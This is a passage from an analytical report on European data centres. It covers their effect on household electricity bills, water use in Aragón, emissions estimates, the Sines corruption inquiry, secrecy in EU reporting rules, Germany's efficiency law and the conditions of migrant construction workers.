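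Fearon estimates that data centres added €715 million to Irish households' electricity bills between 2015 and 2023. That is about €360 for an average household, or €40 a year. The Journal's *Ireland's data centre energy drain* gives €263, but €360 fits the number of Irish households better. The effect was largest during the gas crisis of 2022, when data centres added 8.5 percent to bills. Friends of the Earth's *The cost of data centre growth in Ireland* (2026) projects another €1.43 billion between 2025 and 2034 if policy does not change.

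The direction of this result is convincing for a country that relies so heavily on gas. The size is less certain, because simulations of this kind usually assume the same power stations with and without the data centres. Investors might have built fewer wind farms without the data centres, in which case prices would have fallen by less than the simulation suggests. The headline figure also covers only wholesale costs, so it leaves out any saving from spreading network charges over more electricity.

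*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) found the opposite effect across American states. Developers may choose states where they expect electricity to stay cheap, so simply comparing data-centre construction with electricity prices would mislead. The study therefore used a method called instrumental variables. This required a factor that influenced where data centres went but had no other link to recent electricity prices. The factor chosen was the length of motorway planned in each state in 1947, after adjusting for population and GDP.

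They estimate that 10 percent more data-centre capacity lowered residential prices by about 0.4 percent. Between 2019 and 2024, that amounted to a 6 percent reduction for the average customer. They attribute this to data centres sharing the fixed costs of the grid and to new power stations being cheaper on average than the existing ones.

The study's weak point is the motorway plan, which predicts the location of data centres only moderately well. Motorways also attract factories and warehouses, which could affect electricity prices by themselves. Two of the three authors work for EPRI, a research institute funded largely by power companies, which profit from selling more electricity. Still, the study covers costs that Fearon's leaves out, and evidence from Virginia gives it some support. Data centres in Virginia use over 20 percent of the electricity, much as in Ireland, and prices there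 have risen at about the average American rate. However, Virginia belongs to a huge interconnected grid that can bring in power from other states.

Watten and colleagues warn that shortages could reverse their result, and a model of Texas suggests how. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) modelled the Texan power system with 371 announced data-centre projects added, totalling 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In a representative case, household electricity became 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour more expensive, or about $66 a year for a household using 4 megawatt-hours. Wholesale prices caused 68 percent of the increase and transmission charges the rest. When the model allowed new gas plants near the data centres, the increase fell to 0.92 cents. When it excluded data centres from sharing transmission costs, the increase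 rose to 1.87 cents.

These results are compatible because the conditions differ. In the American data, demand grew slowly on grids with spare capacity. The Texan model adds nearly half of the state's record peak demand within a few years, on the assumption that developers build everything they have announced. Ireland's situation is closer to the Texan model, because its data centres grew quickly and companies have struggled to complete new power stations on time. The Texan result also suggests that substations, the focus of some Irish politicians, account for the smaller part of the cost.

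British estimates disagree on whether data centres would raise or lower household bills. The consultancy BCG calculates that 14 gigawatts of new data centres could take £35 off every household's bill by 2035, whereas the Scottish Greens warned of an extra £317 in Scotland. BCG's figure depends on building the sites without significant new generation. That is hard to believe, because at 70 percent of capacity they would use almost 10 gigawatts on average, or about 30 percent of what Britain now generates. Boswall makes a better argument for lower bills in *Data Centres' Dilution Dividend*. Boswall accepts that wholesale prices rise at first, but expects the increase to fade within two to four years as generators respond, while the saving on network charges lasts for decades. That is plausible where companies can build new supply in four years, which they often cannot do in Ireland.

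### Aragón: water and land

As Ireland and other established locations fill up, developers may build more in southern Europe. *Powering the Future of AI* (Hemmati, Oluleye and Charitopoulos, 2026) models the power systems of 33 European countries up to 2050. In the model, data-centre growth in Ireland, Germany and the Netherlands levels off after 2030, while Spain and Portugal gain 16 gigawatts thanks to solar power, onshore wind and batteries, with gas plants as backup. Without AI, Spain exports over 50 terawatt-hours a year to France, but in a moderate AI scenario it becomes a net importer of 20 terawatt-hours a year.

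In 2022, Amazon opened data centres in Aragón, a dry and thinly populated region in north-east Spain. In May 2024, it announced that it would invest €15.7 billion there by 2033.

The regional government handled the expansion as a project of general interest. Under this procedure, the region itself approves the land use, its decision overrides municipal plans, and deadlines are shorter than usual. Faster approval may be worth more than a subsidy to a company that loses millions with each month of delay, and it costs the region nothing directly. However, municipalities lose much of their power to refuse a project or bargain over it.

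The Guardian reported in April 2025 that three new Amazon sites in Aragón had permission to use about 756,000 cubic metres of water a year. Amazon had also asked to increase the water supply of its three existing sites by 48 percent, saying climate change would bring more heatwaves. The campaign group Tu Nube Seca Mi Río ("Your Cloud Is Drying My River") wanted a moratorium on new data centres in Spain. Amazon replied that it intends to return more water to communities than it uses by 2030, and that it pays for local water-saving projects.

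The quantity is small compared with what farming uses. If a hectare of maize needs 7,000 cubic metres a year, 756,000 cubic metres would irrigate about 108 hectares, and Aragón has roughly 400,000 hectares of irrigated land. For a village, though, the timing matters more than the regional total. A data centre that cools by evaporation needs the most water on the hottest days, when rivers are low and farmers need it too. Repairing leaky pipes saves water over the year but does not necessarily help in August. *Europe’s data centre plans could hike electricity use tenfold, erasing renewable gains* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) describes the area around Amazon's site near Huesca as exposed to drought and high water stress, and counts hundreds of planned projects in water-stressed parts of Europe.

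A region can largely avoid this conflict by requiring air-cooled chillers, which use more electricity. That is a reasonable trade-off where sun and wind are plentiful, although electricity is the larger demand in Aragón anyway. The Guardian reported that the new data centres there would use more electricity than the whole region did at the time. If so, the power lines and solar farms needed to supply them will probably change the landscape more than the data centres themselves.

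### The Investigate Europe count

Schmidt and Joyner's article describes the largest attempt so far to add up these effects across the continent. Investigate Europe, a group of journalists, worked with the non-profit Data for Good, the consultancy Hubblo and media outlets in 12 countries. They collected details of about 2,900 data centres in 32 countries, some 800 of them planned, from commercial databases, operators' statements, planning documents and satellite images. They then estimated how much electricity and water each site uses, or would use, and the resulting emissions.

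Bot Mutiny's *AI Datacentres in Europe Could Add 116m Tonnes of Yearly Emissions* (2026) puts present emissions from data centres in Europe at 17 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year. If developers build the planned sites and run them at full capacity, emissions would rise by 116 million tonnes, roughly what Belgium emits, to about 130 million. Electricity use would rise from 77 to 733 terawatt-hours, more than Germany used in 2025. In Finland, the planned sites could use more than twice what the country's renewable sources generate.

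The American companies Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta run half of the 76 hyperscale projects that together produce almost a third of current emissions. Google, whose sites in the Netherlands and Belgium top the list, objected that the count leaves out its purchases of clean energy. The objection has some merit when a purchase pays for a wind farm that nobody would otherwise have built, but less when the company buys power from existing ones.

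The large figures depend on the assumption that developers build every planned site and run it at full capacity around the clock. Schmidt and Joyner think developers are unlikely to complete every project. The extra 656 terawatt-hours correspond to a constant load of 75 gigawatts, five times the IT capacity that the European Data Centre Association counted in all of Europe's data centres in 2025.

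Existing sites run below full load. Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60 to 80 percent of capacity. Irish data centres draw about 0.87 gigawatts on average, 44 percent of the 2 gigawatts they have under contract, partly because some of the contracted sites are unfinished. The count's estimate for today, 77 terawatt-hours, is about 59 percent of what the association's figure would imply at full load. The tenfold increase therefore seems to come from comparing actual use today with maximum use in future.

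The table scales the count's increase to less extreme assumptions, and supposes that the cancelled sites would have been as polluting as the rest.

| Planned capacity that developers build | Average load | Extra electricity per year | Extra emissions per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 656 TWh | 116m tonnes |
| All | 70% | 459 TWh | 81m tonnes |
| Half | 70% | 230 TWh | 41m tonnes |
| A quarter | 70% | 115 TWh | 20m tonnes |

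Even the last row would more than double today's consumption and emissions, and it is above most forecasts. Hemmati and colleagues cite the International Energy Agency's estimate that European data centres will use 115 terawatt-hours in 2030, and estimates of 150 to 168 from McKinsey and the market analysts ICIS. Developers would need to add only 14 percent of the count's increase to reach 168, and 32 percent to reach 287, the highest 2030 forecast that Hemmati and colleagues cite. Balkan Green Energy News' *Data centers threaten to derail Europe's energy transition* treats the 287 as an addition to other demand, which would put the total at over 360 terawatt-hours.

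The difference between planned and expected electricity use is especially large in Britain. Bot Mutiny reports that the planned British sites could use more electricity than all the country's renewable sources generate (over 140 terawatt-hours in 2024). Britain's grid operator expects data centres to use 20 to 41 terawatt-hours in 2035, according to *Capacity Credit of Data-Centre Flexibility* (2026). A count based on plans will include some of the speculative projects in the British grid queue.

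The forecasts may be too low, since most predate the large investment pledges of 2026. They also stop at a fixed year, whereas the count gives no date by which developers would finish. But power lines take years to build, and the EU's target is to triple capacity in five to seven years. At today's levels of use, tripled capacity would consume about 230 terawatt-hours, less than a third of the count's total. The count is useful for showing how much developers have proposed and which countries would have the most trouble if they connected everything, but it is a poor forecast for 2030.

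The emissions figure of 116 million tonnes a year needs a further correction, because Europe's power supply will change as demand grows. In the 21 AI scenarios that Hemmati and colleagues modelled, data centres use between 73 and 723 terawatt-hours of extra electricity a year by 2050. The highest scenario exceeds even the count's increase of 656 terawatt-hours. Yet cumulative emissions between 2030 and 2050 exceed the planned path by only 67 to 181 million tonnes, or at most about 9 million a year, because the modelled power system adds wind farms, nuclear plants and other low-carbon supply to meet the demand.

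That may be too optimistic, since the model minimises the cost of the whole continent's power system and real governments do not. The EU also caps the total emissions of power stations and industry. If the cap holds, burning extra gas for a data centre raises the price of emission permits and forces other power stations or factories to emit less. Part of the damage would then be higher costs for European factories instead of higher emissions.

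Planning for too many data centres is expensive as well. Hemmati and colleagues also modelled a collapse in AI demand after 2035. In that scenario, gas plants built for the data centres stay in service, investors build less wind and solar power, and electricity costs €2 to €4 more per megawatt-hour than if AI had kept growing. A government that treated the count as a forecast and expanded its grid to match could leave households paying for unneeded power lines.

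Better data would narrow the range. Operators already report the consumption of individual sites to the authorities, but EU rules keep those figures confidential, so Investigate Europe had to estimate them.

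## Environmental rules: Sines, the EU database and Germany's efficiency law

The confidentiality rule that left Investigate Europe to estimate each site's consumption is the best-documented case of companies shaping Europe's environmental rules for data centres. Critics of hosting expect more such cases, but some changes do much more harm than others. A government can weaken a rule for everyone, bend it for one project, or simplify the procedure while keeping the protection. The EU weakened its reporting rule. In Portugal, prosecutors suspect that officials bent rules for a data centre at Sines, although an appeal court saw no sign of a crime. Germany's proposed changes to its efficiency law would simplify some parts and weaken others.

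### Sines: the allegations and the courts

Start Campus is developing a data-centre complex near the port of Sines, on the coast south of Lisbon, and plans to expand it to 1.2 gigawatts. On 7 November 2023, investigators carried out more than 40 searches and detained five people in Operação Influencer, a case that covers the data centre, lithium mining and hydrogen. According to The Portugal News (2023), prosecutors opened a separate inquiry at the Supreme Court into the prime minister, António Costa. He resigned, and the president then called early elections. According to Digital Journal, Costa was suspected of helping to draft a planning law that benefited the data-centre company.

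Prosecutors alleged that Start Campus was paying Diogo Lacerda Machado, a lawyer and friend of Costa, to influence officials, with help from Costa's chief of staff, Vítor Escária. They claimed that pressure had made Portugal's environment agency change its position on whether a part of the project connected with solar parks could skip an environmental impact assessment. In such an assessment, the developer has to study a project's likely damage, and the public can comment before the authorities decide.

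The prosecutors also alleged that the mayor of Sines, Nuno Mascarenhas, had promised to speed up a change to the local zoning plan in return for Start Campus giving €5,000 to a music festival and supporting a youth football club. They claimed that João Galamba, then a minister, had tried to exempt Start Campus from needing a municipal building permit by adding a clause to a law on cutting red tape.

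Most of the people named in the case are *arguidos*, or formal suspects. An arguido has certain rights in the proceedings and must keep the authorities informed of their address, but has not necessarily been charged.

| Name | Role in November 2023 | First judge, November 2023 | After the appeal ruling, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diogo Lacerda Machado | Consultant to Start Campus | Strong indications of influence peddling; €150,000 bail and a travel ban | Arguido, free of bail and travel ban |
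| Vítor Escária | Costa's chief of staff | Strong indications of influence peddling; travel ban | Arguido, free of travel ban |
| Afonso Salema, Rui Oliveira Neves | Executives of Start Campus | Strong indications of influence peddling and of offering an undue advantage; no bail or travel ban | Arguidos, no bail or travel ban |
| Start Campus | The company itself | Strong indications of the same two offences; €600,000 bail | Arguida; it had not appealed |
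| Nuno Mascarenhas | Mayor of Sines | No indications of any crime | Arguido, no bail or travel ban |
| João Galamba | Minister | Alleged conduct would not be a crime | Arguido, never detained |
| António Costa | Prime minister | Not part of this decision | Suspect, never an arguido |

The Tribunal da Relação de Lisboa ruled on the appeal on 17 April 2024. Its three judges held that nothing the prosecutors had described amounted to a crime, and that the tapped phone calls proved only that the conversations had taken place. They also found that the prosecutors had contradicted themselves on the environmental assessment. In some paragraphs the prosecutors said that the environment agency had changed its position under pressure, while in others they indicated that the head of the nature conservation institute had changed position instead.

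The ruling did not end the investigation, because the appeal concerned only the restrictions on the suspects. The investigating judge had to take the next step and might have declared the evidence void, according to Notícias ao Minuto's *Evidence gathered in Operation Influencer could be declared null*. In June 2026 investigators were searching the files of another case, already on trial, for evidence of influence peddling over the Sines approval, according to Executive Digest's *Operação Influencer procura novas provas na Operação Marquês* (2026). In November they still could not read 30 of the 150 devices they had seized, mainly because of appeals by suspects and others whose property they had searched, according to Fonseca's *Operação Influencer. PGR diz que 30 dispositivos apreendidos permanecem inacessíveis*. Prosecutors and the investigating judge also disagree about which of them may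 select the relevant emails, and the Supreme Court has yet to rule. Three years after the searches, the case is still at the inquiry stage, which comes before any charges.

Costa, the former prime minister, is now president of the European Council. In October 2026 prosecutors refused for the sixth time to let him read the file, according to Carvalho's *Ministério Público volta a negar o acesso de António Costa aos documentos* (2026). The prosecutor general's office says the law does not allow it because Costa is not formally a party to the inquiry, Jornal Económico's *Operação Influencer* (2026) reports.

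### When speed becomes a favour

Supporters of hosting want governments to approve data centres faster, and the Sines case partly concerns when faster approval becomes improper. The prosecutors argued that Portuguese law already obliges officials to act promptly, so an official who promises one company extra speed treats others unfairly. The first judge thought that a promise to shorten deadlines was irrelevant under criminal law.

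Even if the judge is right about the criminal law, the prosecutors have a point about fairness, because a company that can call the prime minister's office has an advantage over one that cannot. According to the prosecutors' appeal, the mayor told the judge that Start Campus's representatives always seemed a step ahead, pressed harder than other developers and kept asking why deadlines could not be shorter.

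Deadlines that apply to every developer avoid this problem. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law, separate from the faster permits planned for acceleration zones, that would set deadlines for authorities to respond to environmental assessments and limit public consultation to 90 days. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) reports that Microsoft had asked a Commission official for capped deadlines weeks earlier. It also quotes a lawyer at the environmental group ClientEarth who fears that people will miss their chance to spot serious problems. But existing EU law guarantees the public only 30 days to comment, so a 90-day limit would still allow a proper consultation. The deadlines for authorities are riskier, because an understaffed agency may approve a project it has not had time to examine.

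Despite the investigation, Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it would invest $10 billion in AI infrastructure at Sines with Start Campus, Nscale and Nvidia, beginning with 12,600 Nvidia chips. If the chips use as much power each as those planned for Loughton, they will need about 27 megawatts, or 2 percent of the campus's planned capacity. Renting them for five years at the average rate in Microsoft's first Narvik contract would cost about $1.5 billion, so most of the $10 billion probably depends on later phases.

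Permits seem to have been an important obstacle for Start Campus, though the environmental assessment was only one of them. According to prosecutors, the company also pressed officials about zoning and its grid connection. They quote Lacerda Machado as telling the judge that Escária could have rung the mayor to say the town hall was a year and a half late. By the Carnegie estimate, a delay that long costs a 100-megawatt site about $825 million, which gives any developer a strong motive to press officials for speed.

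If the solar parks were wrongly spared an assessment, residents lost the chance to object, but nobody has established that in court. A more certain harm is that, after three years, Portuguese voters still do not know whether the suspicions that brought down their government were justified. Sines is also weak evidence about American AI companies in particular, because Microsoft made its commitment two years after the searches.

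### How the EU's site figures became secret

The EU's revised Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires data centres above 500 kilowatts to publish figures such as their energy use, water use and share of renewable energy, except where the information is a trade secret or otherwise confidential. Each member state has to write a directive's requirements into its own law. The directive left the details to a delegated regulation, which the Commission writes and which the European Parliament and the member states can reject but not amend.

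The Commission's first draft, in December 2023, provided for publication "in aggregated form". Schmidt and Joyner found that in early 2024 Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, each proposed adding the same article. The regulation of March 2024 contains that article almost word for word, obliging the Commission and member states to "keep confidential all information and key performance indicators for individual data centres". AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern*, written with the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, shows that the Commission also copied a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose.

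The Commission replied that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. The first draft would indeed not have published figures for individual sites, but a resident or journalist could still have asked an authority for them and challenged a refusal. The companies' article was meant to block such requests. In early 2025 a senior Commission official emailed national authorities to remind them that they had to keep the figures confidential.

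The companies said they were protecting commercial interests. DigitalEurope warned that the Commission might have to release data to "competitors and NGOs". The concern about competitors is reasonable up to a point, because a site's electricity use could show a rival how many of its servers are busy. But the directive already protected trade secrets, and a rival would learn much less from a site's water use.

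Campaigners' requests worry the companies for a different reason, which is that site figures could help opponents of data centres in Europe. AlgorithmWatch cites an estimate that at least $156 billion of American data-centre projects stalled or failed to go ahead in 2025, and attributes much of the slowdown to local opposition. Companies therefore have a motive to keep the figures secret, but residents need them for the same reason. Microsoft says it supports greater transparency and is taking steps towards it, while protecting confidential business information.

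### The legal argument

The strongest legal objection comes from the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information held by public authorities. Authorities may withhold commercial secrets, but they must interpret that exception narrowly and weigh it against the public interest. They may not use it to withhold relevant information about emissions.

Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could break EU transparency rules. One of them, Jerzy Jendrośka, spent 19 years on the body that oversees the convention and could not recall a comparable case. Another, Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam, argues that authorities must decide case by case which information deserves protection. The clause instead makes every figure for every site confidential in advance, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to weigh the public interest.

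The special rule on emissions may be less useful to campaigners. Most of the emissions a data centre causes come from power stations elsewhere, and a court might not accept that electricity consumption is information about emissions. Exhaust from the backup generators would be an easier case. A delegated regulation may not contradict its directive, and campaigners can also argue that this one does, because the directive makes publication the norm and confidentiality the exception.

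People close to the Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that it feared operators would stop reporting if their figures became public. Yet only about 770 data centres, 36 percent of those required to report, had done so. The Commission considered 80 percent of the data reliable, so it has dependable figures for under a third of the sites. Reporting might have been worse without the clause, but member states can enforce a legal duty with fines and need not reward companies for obeying it.

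### A grade for each data centre

In April 2026 the Commission published a draft revision that largely kept the clause. In May, thirty-five members of the European Parliament wrote to the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, demanding that the Commission "delete Microsoft's amendment" (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*).

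On 21 September the Commission adopted a rating scheme for individual data centres above 500 kilowatts. CircleID's *EU Sets Sustainability Labels for Larger Data Centers* reports that the scheme grades their energy and water efficiency from A to G, like the EU's refrigerator labels. It also covers the reuse of waste heat, clean electricity generated on site and the ability to use less power when the grid is short of electricity. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports that the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had two months to examine the scheme. The first labels should appear in 2027, and the Commission plans a review by the end of 2028.

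The industry association CCIA criticised the scheme in *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (Peters, 2026). Cooling takes more energy or water in Aragón than in Narvik, so a single scale could penalise a site for its weather. According to the European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026), the scheme has the narrower aim of making it easier to compare data centres in the same region.

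The labels will give residents new information, but an efficiency grade does not show how much a site consumes. Suppose a 10-megawatt data centre evaporates one litre of water for each kilowatt-hour its computers use, and a 300-megawatt one evaporates a fifth of a litre. Running constantly, the small site would use about 88,000 cubic metres of water a year and the large one about 526,000. The large site would get the better grade for water but use six times as much. Residents deciding whether to object to a site need the total, which the April draft would have kept confidential.

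The reporting rule was never an important obstacle to investment. Operators already measure their electricity and water use, if only to check their bills, and sending in the figures costs almost nothing compared with building the site. At most, publication might have strengthened local opposition to some projects. Without published figures, the public lost a way to check companies' promises, such as Amazon's pledge to return more water to communities than it uses.

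This is the best evidence so far for the critics' claim that governments weaken rules for technology companies. It is weaker evidence that competition for investment is the cause, because the published documents do not show Microsoft threatening to build elsewhere. The companies had the simpler advantage of taking part in a technical consultation that few residents would have noticed and supplying a finished text.

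Germany may also adopt a similar clause. AlgorithmWatch reports that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and the German industry association Bitkom have lobbied for German law to treat figures for individual sites as business secrets, arguing that it should match EU law.

### Germany's efficiency law

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 goes beyond reporting and limits a data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the electricity the whole site uses divided by the electricity its computers use. At a PUE of 1.2, cooling and other overheads add 20 percent to the computers' electricity use. The Act also requires new data centres to reuse part of their energy as heat, usually to warm nearby buildings. The required share is 10 percent for sites that open from July 2026 and 20 percent for those that open from July 2028.

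| | EU directive | German Act | Draft revision, as Grimm describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest site covered | 500 kW for reporting | 300 kW | No change mentioned |
| Efficiency of new sites | Report it | PUE of 1.2 or better | PUE of 1.3 or better |
| Waste heat | Above 1 MW, use it where feasible | Reuse 10 to 20 percent at new sites | AI data centres exempt |

Grimm calls the German Act "gold-plating", meaning that Germany added its own demands when it put an EU directive into national law, and says that the EU asked for none of them. That is right about the lower threshold and the efficiency limit. But the directive does require sites above 1 megawatt to use their waste heat unless they can show that this is technically or economically unfeasible, and Germany added a fixed percentage to that requirement.

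The efficiency limit is probably a minor obstacle for large American companies. Grimm notes that hyperscalers such as Google already achieve a PUE between 1.1 and 1.2. They have good reason to, because at a site with 100 megawatts of computers, improving the PUE from 1.3 to 1.2 saves up to 88 gigawatt-hours a year, worth about $8 million at Grimm's European price. Loosening the limit would mostly help less efficient operators, each of which could use up to 8 percent more electricity for the same computing. In some places a strict limit could also encourage operators to save electricity by evaporating more water, and it would be better to limit water use there as well.

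Developers have a stronger complaint about waste heat. They can design an efficient cooling system themselves, but they cannot reuse heat without a customer close by, and pipes are expensive. A site with a gigawatt of computers and a PUE of 1.2 would have to find a use for about 240 megawatts of heat continuously to meet the 20 percent requirement. That is enough for about 210,000 homes, if each needs 10 megawatt-hours a year. Homes need little heating in summer, so the site would need an even larger city nearby, and land and spare grid capacity are usually scarcest near large cities.

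The Act makes exceptions, for example when the operator of a nearby heat network declines to take the heat, but a developer has to negotiate before it knows whether one applies. If the negotiations delayed a 100-megawatt site by six months, the delay would cost about $275 million by the Carnegie estimate. The rule is therefore a real obstacle for very large sites, although exempting them would not add to Germany's grid capacity.

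Exempting AI data centres would give up much of the benefit, because they are the largest new sources of heat and liquid cooling can deliver that heat at a more useful temperature than air cooling. The German government wants to add about 1.5 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2030, according to Grimm. If these sites ran at 70 percent of capacity with a PUE of 1.2, reusing 10 to 20 percent of their energy would heat roughly 110,000 to 220,000 homes. The draft would not eliminate all of this reuse, because some sites would qualify for an exception anyway and the EU's weaker requirement would still apply.

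Germany could simplify the rule and still have most of the heat reused. It could drop the fixed percentage and instead require every large site to include equipment for supplying heat and to offer that heat to local networks at cost. Developers would then know their obligations before choosing a site, and towns could connect later. Norway's rule, which Nscale broke at Narvik, is even milder.

The European Commission is consulting until 14 December 2026 on EU-wide minimum performance standards for data centres, and plans to propose a law in the second quarter of 2027. If that law includes a binding efficiency limit, Germany could have to tighten its own limit again soon after relaxing it. A common limit would also make it harder for developers to press one member state for looser rules by threatening to build in another.

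## Jobs and working conditions: a Microsoft project in Sweden

When governments announce a data centre, they usually say how many jobs it will create. That number tends to combine temporary building work, permanent jobs at the finished site, and indirect jobs at suppliers, shops and other businesses. Economists estimate the indirect jobs by modelling how the spending spreads, so nobody can count them afterwards.

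In 2024, Northumberland County Council expected Blackstone's planned site at Blyth to create over 2,700 indirect jobs and more than 1,600 direct ones. Of the direct jobs, 1,200 were in construction, which leaves about 400 permanent posts. At Sines, Start Campus promised up to 1,200 direct jobs and 8,000 indirect ones in 2021, when it planned to build about 450 megawatts of capacity for €3.5 billion. The table uses Grimm's figure of 720 megawatts for Blyth and converts Blackstone's £10 billion to €11.5 billion.

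| Promised jobs | Number | Per megawatt | Per €1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blyth, construction | 1,200 | 1.7 | 0.10 |
| Blyth, permanent | about 400 | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| Blyth, indirect (modelled) | 2,700 | 3.8 | 0.23 |
| Sines, direct | 1,200 | 2.7 | 0.34 |
| Sines, indirect (modelled) | 8,000 | 18 | 2.3 |

The number of direct jobs Start Campus promised looks optimistic. Per megawatt, it is almost five times the number of permanent posts at Blyth. Microsoft and Google together employed only 530 full-time workers at their data centres in North Holland in early 2022, 135 of them security staff, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Infrastructure or Intrusion?*. Greenhouses at the Agriport A7 business park employed 2,450.

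The ratios of jobs to investment are also too high, because the £10 billion figure for Blyth probably leaves out most of the cost of the chips. At Loughton's published cost per megawatt, a fully equipped site at Blyth would cost nearly £29 billion, or about £72 million for each permanent job.

Most of the direct jobs at Blyth are therefore in construction, and at many European sites migrants do most of that work. Dawn Childs, who runs the British operator Pure Data Centres Group, said there are "not enough skilled construction workers to go around" (BBC's *Worker shortage hampers datacentre boom*).

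A shortage of workers should push wages up, unless employers agree not to compete for them. In late 2024 the European Commission confirmed that it was investigating possible agreements of this kind among data-centre construction companies. The Irish Times (2024) reported that officials had raided the Dublin offices of two Irish contractors, Sisk and Jones Engineering. The raids do not prove that either company broke the law.

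### What workers told reporters

Investigate Europe spent five months investigating how companies build data centres in Europe. It worked with media partners in nine countries and examined sites in Sweden, Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands. *Electrocutions, Intimidation and Wage Theft Haunt Europe’s Data Center Workers* (McNamara and Daalder, 2026) draws on interviews with migrant workers and on dozens of health records, payslips, phone messages, photographs and videos.

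The worst accident they describe happened in March 2026 at Google's €5 billion campus in Saint-Ghislain, Belgium. A Romanian electrical tester, whom they call Sandu Dumitrescu, had worked almost ten hours when a manager asked for two more tests. Fetching his protective suit would have taken 15 minutes, and people were waiting, so he went without it. He says managers confirmed that the power was off. During the second test the cables were live, and an explosion burned 12 percent of his body. He spent five days in an induced coma.

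Belgium's labour inspectorate closed its investigation at the end of October and found no wrongdoing. Dumitrescu says the inspectors never interviewed him. Google told the reporters that its contracts require suppliers to obey local labour law and keep workplaces safe. Wanted, the Dutch agency that recruited Dumitrescu, said the claims were incorrect but would not discuss them.

At Microsoft's site near Gävle, two hours north of Stockholm, workers complained mostly about pay and housing. InternetUA's *Тяжкі травми і невиплачені зарплати* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's version of the inquiry, reports that 24 people shared one kitchen and 14 men shared one bathroom, in buildings with vermin and no heating in winter. More than 30 workers supplied payslips. Some had worked 50 to 60 hours a week without overtime or holiday pay.

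In February a Romanian worker there fell ill with active tuberculosis, and men who lived with him later developed similar symptoms. Workers say their employer, the construction firm Benbau, warned only a few close contacts, called testing voluntary and moved another man into the patient's place. Swedish authorities said nobody had officially reported an outbreak. Benbau said it takes health and safety seriously and has procedures for complaints. Microsoft pointed to its audits of contractors.

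The payslips and medical records make the individual cases hard to dismiss, but they cannot show how common such treatment is among the quarter of a million people who, by McNamara and Daalder's upper estimate, work on European data-centre sites each day. *Kritik mot säkerheten på svenska datacenterbyggen* (Gasslander, 2026) reports that the Swedish Work Environment Authority has investigated over 50 cases at data-centre sites in five years, but without the number of hours worked, these sites cannot be compared with other building sites. Construction of all kinds is dangerous, and accounted for 776 deaths in the EU in 2024, nearly a quarter of all fatal workplace accidents.

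### How the Romanian workers won a settlement

Microsoft is spending €3 billion at Gävle. Its main contractor is an Irish company, Collen Construction, which oversees 148 firms there. One of them, Benbau, has Irish owners and employs about 200 people on the site.

Most of these firms had no collective agreement with a union, and Byggnads, the established building workers' union, had complained since 2021 that it could hardly see what happened on the site. In 2025 workers there received a message telling them not to talk to union representatives or accept leaflets, because this caused long queues of cars. *Kollektivavtal på Microsoftbygge* (Lundegård, 2026) reports that a person with knowledge of the message confirmed it to the union's magazine but called it a misunderstanding about traffic.

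A much smaller union had more success. Solidariska byggare ("Builders in Solidarity") has years of experience with migrants and belongs to SAC, a syndicalist federation whose members run their own local branches. Its organisers handed out leaflets outside the site in April 2026. Five workers came to the next meeting and joined, and another 35 followed within a month, according to Proletären's *15 miljoner kronor och bättre arbetsmiljö* (2026). They formed a branch and demanded back pay and holiday pay. By October almost a hundred of Benbau's employees were members.

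On 25 October about fifty of them met in central Gävle and voted unanimously to accept Benbau's offer. The company agreed to pay 15 million kronor, about €1.3 million, in missing wages and damages. The union's negotiator, Pelle Sunvisson, says this covers all employees, including those who never joined the union (direkte aktion's *Syndikalistische Bauarbeiter:innen stimmten für historischen Tarifvertrag* (2026)). Divided among 200 people, it comes to 75,000 kronor each, or roughly eight weeks' full-time pay at the old rate.

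The agreement also raises basic pay by 15 percent to 260 kronor (about €23.50) an hour, which Sunvisson says is above the industry average. Workers can save up time for longer stays in Romania, and they elected seven safety representatives. In return, they gave up the right to strike while the agreement lasts. They also put less weight on extra pay for overtime and unsocial hours, because many wanted to work intensively and then go home. The agreement's stated aim is conditions "at least as good" as those of Swedish workers, though not identical. Long working weeks may therefore remain normal at Gävle, though better paid.

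Most of this account comes from the union and newspapers sympathetic to it, but Benbau's agreement to pay 15 million kronor is good evidence that the wage claims had substance.

Hästbacka (2026), a lawyer and member of SAC, writes in *Landmark Collective Agreement for Migrant Workers* that the union had threatened to strike. On a site like this, the threat gave the union strong leverage. Carnegie estimates that each day of delay costs the owner of a 100-megawatt data centre about $1.5 million, almost exactly what Benbau agreed to pay. The 15 percent raise would cost about 12 million kronor a year if 200 people each worked 1,800 hours. Benbau would bear the cost of a delay only if its contract required it to, but the companies above it in the contracting chain had good reason to want a quick settlement.

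### Who is responsible for a subcontractor's workers

The employer owes the worker wages and a safe workplace. The main contractor organises the site, and the client pays for the building and sets the deadline. Each extra firm between the client and the workers takes a share of the price, and the client knows less about the people doing the work.

Under EU law, a posted worker is someone whose employer in one member state sends them temporarily to work in another, and the rules of both countries apply. The worker usually stays in the home country's social insurance, but the host country's rules on pay, hours and safety apply from the first day. After 12 months, or 18 if the employer gives a reason, nearly all of the host country's labour law applies.

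Dumitrescu's accident shows how hard it can be to work out who was in charge. He was a Romanian on a week-by-week contract through a Dutch agency, and his supervisors came from an Estonian company. The main electrical subcontractor on the site was the Irish firm Dornan, and the client was American. If the Dutch agency posted him to Belgium, Belgian safety law protected him fully, but he still could not get a copy of his accident report from Google or Wanted.

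The posting rules may not apply at Gävle, because Benbau AB, which signed the agreement, is formally a Swedish company. People it employs directly are ordinary employees under Swedish law, wherever they or the company's owners come from.

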